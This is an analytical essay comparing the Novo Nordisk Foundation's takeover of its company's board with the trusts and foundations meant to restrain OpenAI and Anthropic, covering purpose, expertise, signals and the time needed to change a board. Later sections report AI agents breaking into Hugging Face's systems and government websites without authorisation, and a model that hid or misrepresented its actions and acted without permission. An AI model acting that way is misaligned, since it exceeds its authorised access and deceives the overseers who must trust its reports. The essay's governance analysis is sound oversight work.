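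One of the paper's authors also doubted that OpenAI's arrangement would last. He told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it made selling shares to the public difficult. OpenAI has postponed its listing, but its president, Greg Brockman, thinks the company will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

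Mark Ørberg and Ofer Eldar are more favourable in a Bloomberg Law article, outlined in Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations*. They argue that OpenAI's structure increasingly resembles that of European enterprise foundations, and contrast it with Anthropic's more mission-centred governance. They think foundation ownership can combine long-term control over the mission with more strategic flexibility. The business school receives funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so it has an interest in the subject, though there is no sign that the Foundation paid for this article.

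Ørberg and Eldar's comparison is convincing about OpenAI's form, and it is compatible with the other paper's point about purpose. It is harder to show that the difference in form explains how the companies behave. As evidence, they cite a dispute between the AI companies and the Pentagon, in which Anthropic seems to have resisted government pressure. But jeanne-s found nothing in Anthropic's official statements about the Trust's part in that decision, and concluded that, from the outside, Dario Amodei appeared to have made the final decision.

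## Does the case show that a trust would fail to stop an AI developer?

The Novo Nordisk case does not show that a trust or foundation would fail to stop an AI developer. It does show that a body controlling a company can push it to go faster, and that replacing directors takes weeks even for an owner who is certain to win the vote. A pessimist could draw a much stronger conclusion from the same events, and most of the claims in that argument are true.

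### The pessimistic argument

1. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a written purpose beyond profit and undisputed control of the company.
2. A rival, Eli Lilly, pulled ahead.
3. The Foundation used its control to make Novo Nordisk faster.
4. So the bodies that control OpenAI and Anthropic will do the same when a rival pulls ahead of them.

The Foundation's control of Novo Nordisk is undisputed, since Novo Holdings casts 77% of the votes. The Foundation's purpose also went beyond profit, though its articles list protecting Novo Nordisk's business first. The sales figures clearly show that Lilly is ahead.

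It is less certain that the Foundation made the company faster. The new chief executive cut costs within weeks, but most of the growth in 2026 came from a pill that Novo Nordisk had developed earlier. The argument can still hold even if the Foundation did not speed the company up, because it depends on what a control body will try to do, and Sørensen said openly that the old board had been too slow.

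The conclusion is the weak part of the argument, because it assumes that control bodies respond to a rival in the same way whatever their purpose. The case doesn't show whether any control body pushes for speed once a rival leads, or whether a control body follows its written purpose. Both hypotheses predict what the Foundation did, because its purpose was to keep the company strong.

An event that is about equally likely under both hypotheses is weak evidence about which is right. If the 2025 intervention had a 40% chance of happening under the first hypothesis and a 35% chance under the second, someone who initially thought the hypotheses equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.35), or about 53%. These numbers are invented, but any similar pair would produce a similarly small change.

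A better test would be a control body whose purpose conflicts with growth. The board of Ben & Jerry's put the company's social mission ahead of sales in 2021, and OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Both boards were willing to risk serious harm to the business, though the OpenAI board's reasons are still disputed. Both boards then lost, which suggests, though from only two cases, that defeat is at least as serious a risk for a restraining body as a lack of will.

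### The opposite lesson

An optimist can point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation got its way. The directors resisted its plans for the board, and seven of them were gone 24 days after the company called the meeting. The Foundation didn't need a court, a regulator or the support of any other shareholder. Perhaps a body that can overcome a board that is too slow can also overcome one that is too reckless.

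OpenAI's board also had legal power in 2023. It dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Altiorem's summary of *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following the staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

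The Foundation had two advantages over that board. Much of Novo Nordisk's value is in patents and factories, which stay behind when people resign, while an AI developer's researchers can take much of their knowledge to a rival. The Foundation was also pushing in the direction investors wanted. Some shareholders disliked how it replaced the board, but none wanted Novo Nordisk to sell less Wegovy. A body that delayed a valuable AI model would face staff and investors who both stand to lose money.

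At Anthropic, the Trust's opponents could go further and remove the Trust itself if all seven co-founders approved and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights supported it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In thezvi's slightly different reading of the prospectus, the founders need the employees. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

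Novo Nordisk's old directors could not take away Novo Holdings' votes, so they resigned. The OpenAI Foundation has similar legal protection, since only its own board can give up its special shares. The optimistic lesson therefore applies better to OpenAI than to Anthropic, although OpenAI's staff have already forced its board to back down.

### What the comparison leaves out

The Foundation faced no safety question in 2025. Regulators such as the FDA, not the Foundation, would normally decide whether a profitable drug was too dangerous to sell. AI developers have much more freedom to make such decisions themselves. In 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The law probably did not already require such checks, or he would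 not have needed to ask.

The Foundation's purpose also favoured growth, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a trust with a different purpose would act. This weakens the pessimistic argument. But the risk of a catastrophe cannot be observed in the way that Novo Nordisk's falling share price could. That supports a different pessimistic argument, that a trust might be willing to stop a developer but never become sure enough that it should.

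The differences are only partly reassuring, because they make an AI control body less likely to demand speed, as the Foundation did, but more likely to do nothing. Designing a better body is easier after looking separately at five conditions that shaped the Foundation's action: its purpose, its income, its members' backgrounds, the signal that prompted it to act and the tool it had.

### Purpose and income

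Anthropic's stated purpose is more like the Danish one than it first appears. Willison (2026) compared versions of the company's incorporation documents. The earliest, from 2021, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions replace that ending with humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings commit Anthropic to developing AI, and neither mentions stopping.

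The purpose gives directors "legal latitude", in the words of Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so it permits restraint but doesn't require it.

Trustees could also sincerely conclude that the trust's purpose requires moving fast. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion article, criticises the company for justifying rapid advances by the need to get ahead of the "least cautious actors". A trustee who accepts that reasoning would think a slower Anthropic endangers humanity, much as Sørensen thought a slow board endangered Novo Nordisk's "stable basis".

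A body meant to restrain an AI developer therefore needs a purpose that explicitly includes demanding delay when necessary. The purpose should also establish whether safety or competition takes priority when they conflict. The rule that OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions partly establishes this, but the directors must still decide whether falling behind would harm the mission.

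The Foundation could have waited several years for Novo Nordisk to recover without cutting its grants, but it acted within months. Money therefore explains less of its decision than one might expect. Giving trustees no financial stake, as Anthropic does, removes one motive for acting quickly but not the others.

The people around the trustees would still have a financial stake in the company. According to NPR, each of Anthropic's co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. That averages about $44 million per employee. Those employees might help the founders overrule the Trust, so a designer has to consider the financial interests of anyone who can override a trust as well as those of its trustees.

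A foundation that does own shares could follow the example of Novo Holdings, which has large investments outside the Novo group. The OpenAI Foundation could withstand a long delay more easily if it paid for its charitable work from assets other than OpenAI shares.

### Members who can judge the evidence

The Foundation's board, led by a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, knew the drug business well enough to understand what a falling share of new patients meant without the company's directors explaining it. This knowledge made its members quick to notice a commercial problem, but it may also have made them too sure of their own solution.

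Anthropic's trustees have less direct experience of the risks they are supposed to watch. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined the Trust in October 2026, and that the Trust advises the company on major decisions involving AI risks. The other trustees come from global health, national security and economics. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that Stubbs is the Trust's first physicist and filled one of two vacant seats.

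Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about how AI can make research harder to reproduce. He can probably question a technical report better than most people. But evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities are specialised, and the company's own staff usually write them. The OpenAI Foundation has an advantage here, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano both do research on AI safety.

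The Danish experience suggests that a board acts on the problems its members understand. A body meant to restrain an AI developer therefore needs several members who can dispute a safety evaluation, since a single expert among five trustees could easily be absent or wrong. Preferably it would also have some technical staff of its own. The experts' independence matters too, because many of the people best able to judge these models have worked for the companies that make them.

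### A signal that everyone can see

Novo Nordisk's falling share price and repeated forecast cuts were public. The Foundation and the old directors disagreed about what to do, but neither denied that something had gone wrong.

Anthropic's trustees now have a similar signal of the company's commercial health in its share price. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That close was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. A delay to a model could cause a fall of that size within hours, and everyone would know about it.

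The benefit of a delay is much harder to see, because an accident that doesn't happen has no measurable cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. That would be a good test of the trustees as well.

Still, dangerous AI does produce some signals before a catastrophe. OpenAI had two in the summer of 2026. Its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training in response to both. A threshold that a company sets in advance can therefore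 provide some of the warning that the share price provided at Novo Nordisk.

However, the company does the measuring and usually sees the result first. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to risk reports. The board and the Trust then receive the approved reports and the reviewers' feedback. This description comes from Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, which is a weak source for policy details.

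If it is right, the trustees depend on management for their main signal, whereas the Foundation could look up Novo Nordisk's share price at any time. A restraining body should receive test results when management does and have the right to order its own tests. It also helps to decide beforehand which results require the body to meet. Otherwise its members may spend the most important weeks arguing about whether there is a problem.

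### How long it takes to change a board

The Foundation acted through its power to choose directors. The new board was elected 182 days after Jørgensen's departure was announced and 24 days after the EGM was called. An AI developer can do a lot in that time. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

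| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Jørgensen's departure announced to new Novo Nordisk board | 182 days |
| Novo Nordisk's EGM called to vote | 24 days |
| GPT-6 Astra to planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 to 58 days |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | about 21 days |
| OpenAI's August pause in training models for deployment | 14 days |
| OpenAI's time limit for dismissing a serious alert as false | 30 minutes |

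Suppose a control body discovers on 3 September that the Astra models are dangerous, and can act only by changing the board. If that takes 24 days, the new directors arrive on 27 September, in time to stop GPT-6.1 in October. But customers will have had Astra for more than three weeks, and Sol and Luna will probably have been released too. If it takes 182 days, the new directors arrive on 4 March 2027. At a rate of one new model every 28 to 58 days, the company could have released three to six more models by then.

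The comparison is a little unfair to control bodies. The 182 days include a summer when the Foundation was not yet trying to replace the board, and most of the 24 days were the notice period Danish law requires. The OpenAI Foundation and the Trust each hold all the shares in their class, so they may be able to act without waiting for a general meeting. The Foundation also got Jørgensen to leave without a vote, after a few weeks of talks. Directors who know an owner can replace them may give way much sooner.

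But even 24 days can be too long, because an AI model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that sets off a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The power to choose directors therefore works for changing a company's general direction, which is what the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted. A body that has to stop a particular model also needs a veto over releases and training runs, and rules that let staff stop a dangerous run without waiting for the body to meet. The OpenAI Foundation's veto over releases meets only part of these requirements.

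Anthropic's board could become slower to change. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups. Only about a third of the seats will then come up for election in any year, whereas all of Novo Nordisk's shareholder-elected directors face election every year. Anthropic's trustees could still act sooner if they keep their power to remove the directors they appoint, but that power would matter more than their right to elect them.

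### Who decided the pauses of 2026

AI developers slowed down several times in 2026, and management seems to have made the decisions. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Altman said the company acted because its models' abilities were advancing so quickly, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work.

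In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Days later the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Asianet Newsable reports that the model more often hid or misrepresented what it had done, and acted without asking for permission.

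EdexLive, NPR and Asianet Newsable do not mention the OpenAI Foundation or its safety committee in reporting these decisions. The committee may still have played a part, since many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and staff may hold back a model because they expect the committee to veto it. The Danish case suggests that the lack of any mention is limited evidence, because outsiders learned only in October 2025 that the Foundation and the directors had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen in the spring.

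Anthropic also temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models off the market in June, during a dispute with the Trump administration over their cybersecurity. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* reports the withdrawal but does not mention any role for the trustees. Government pressure seems the more likely reason.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that competition doesn't always stop a developer from slowing down. The company held back GPT-6.1 the same day Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's faster pace. Slowing down was also expensive. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and an estimated 20% increase in the computing power needed to run the models the company monitors.

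But OpenAI had just released three models when it held back the fourth, and a spokesperson said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company did not yet have to choose between safety and falling far behind, but Altman apparently saw that choice coming. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed with staff in September whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

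### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 comes closer to what the pessimist would expect. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy, dated 24 February, replaced that promise with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the newsletter writer itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

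The newsletter presents this as the latest of several retreats. In October 2024 Anthropic had replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and then to 1.7 a year later. The timing is consistent with commercial success having weakened the policy, but much else changed at Anthropic over those years.

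There seems to be no public record of whether the trustees approved the February policy change, opposed it or knew of it beforehand. They were in a weak position at the time. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that two founding trustees left in January as Cuéllar joined. That apparently left only three trustees. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April, seven weeks after the policy change. In February the trustees could advise and object, but their appointees could not outvote the other directors.

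The trustees had more power after April, but Anthropic still did not restore the promise. Its leaders called in September for AI developers to slow down, but on thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the company will not do so alone. It would accept outside evaluators without waiting for other developers, and leave the rest to an industry-wide agreement. The trustees may have tried and failed to change this. They may equally think that a pause by one company would only help its rivals, in which case giving them more power over directors would not bring the promise back.
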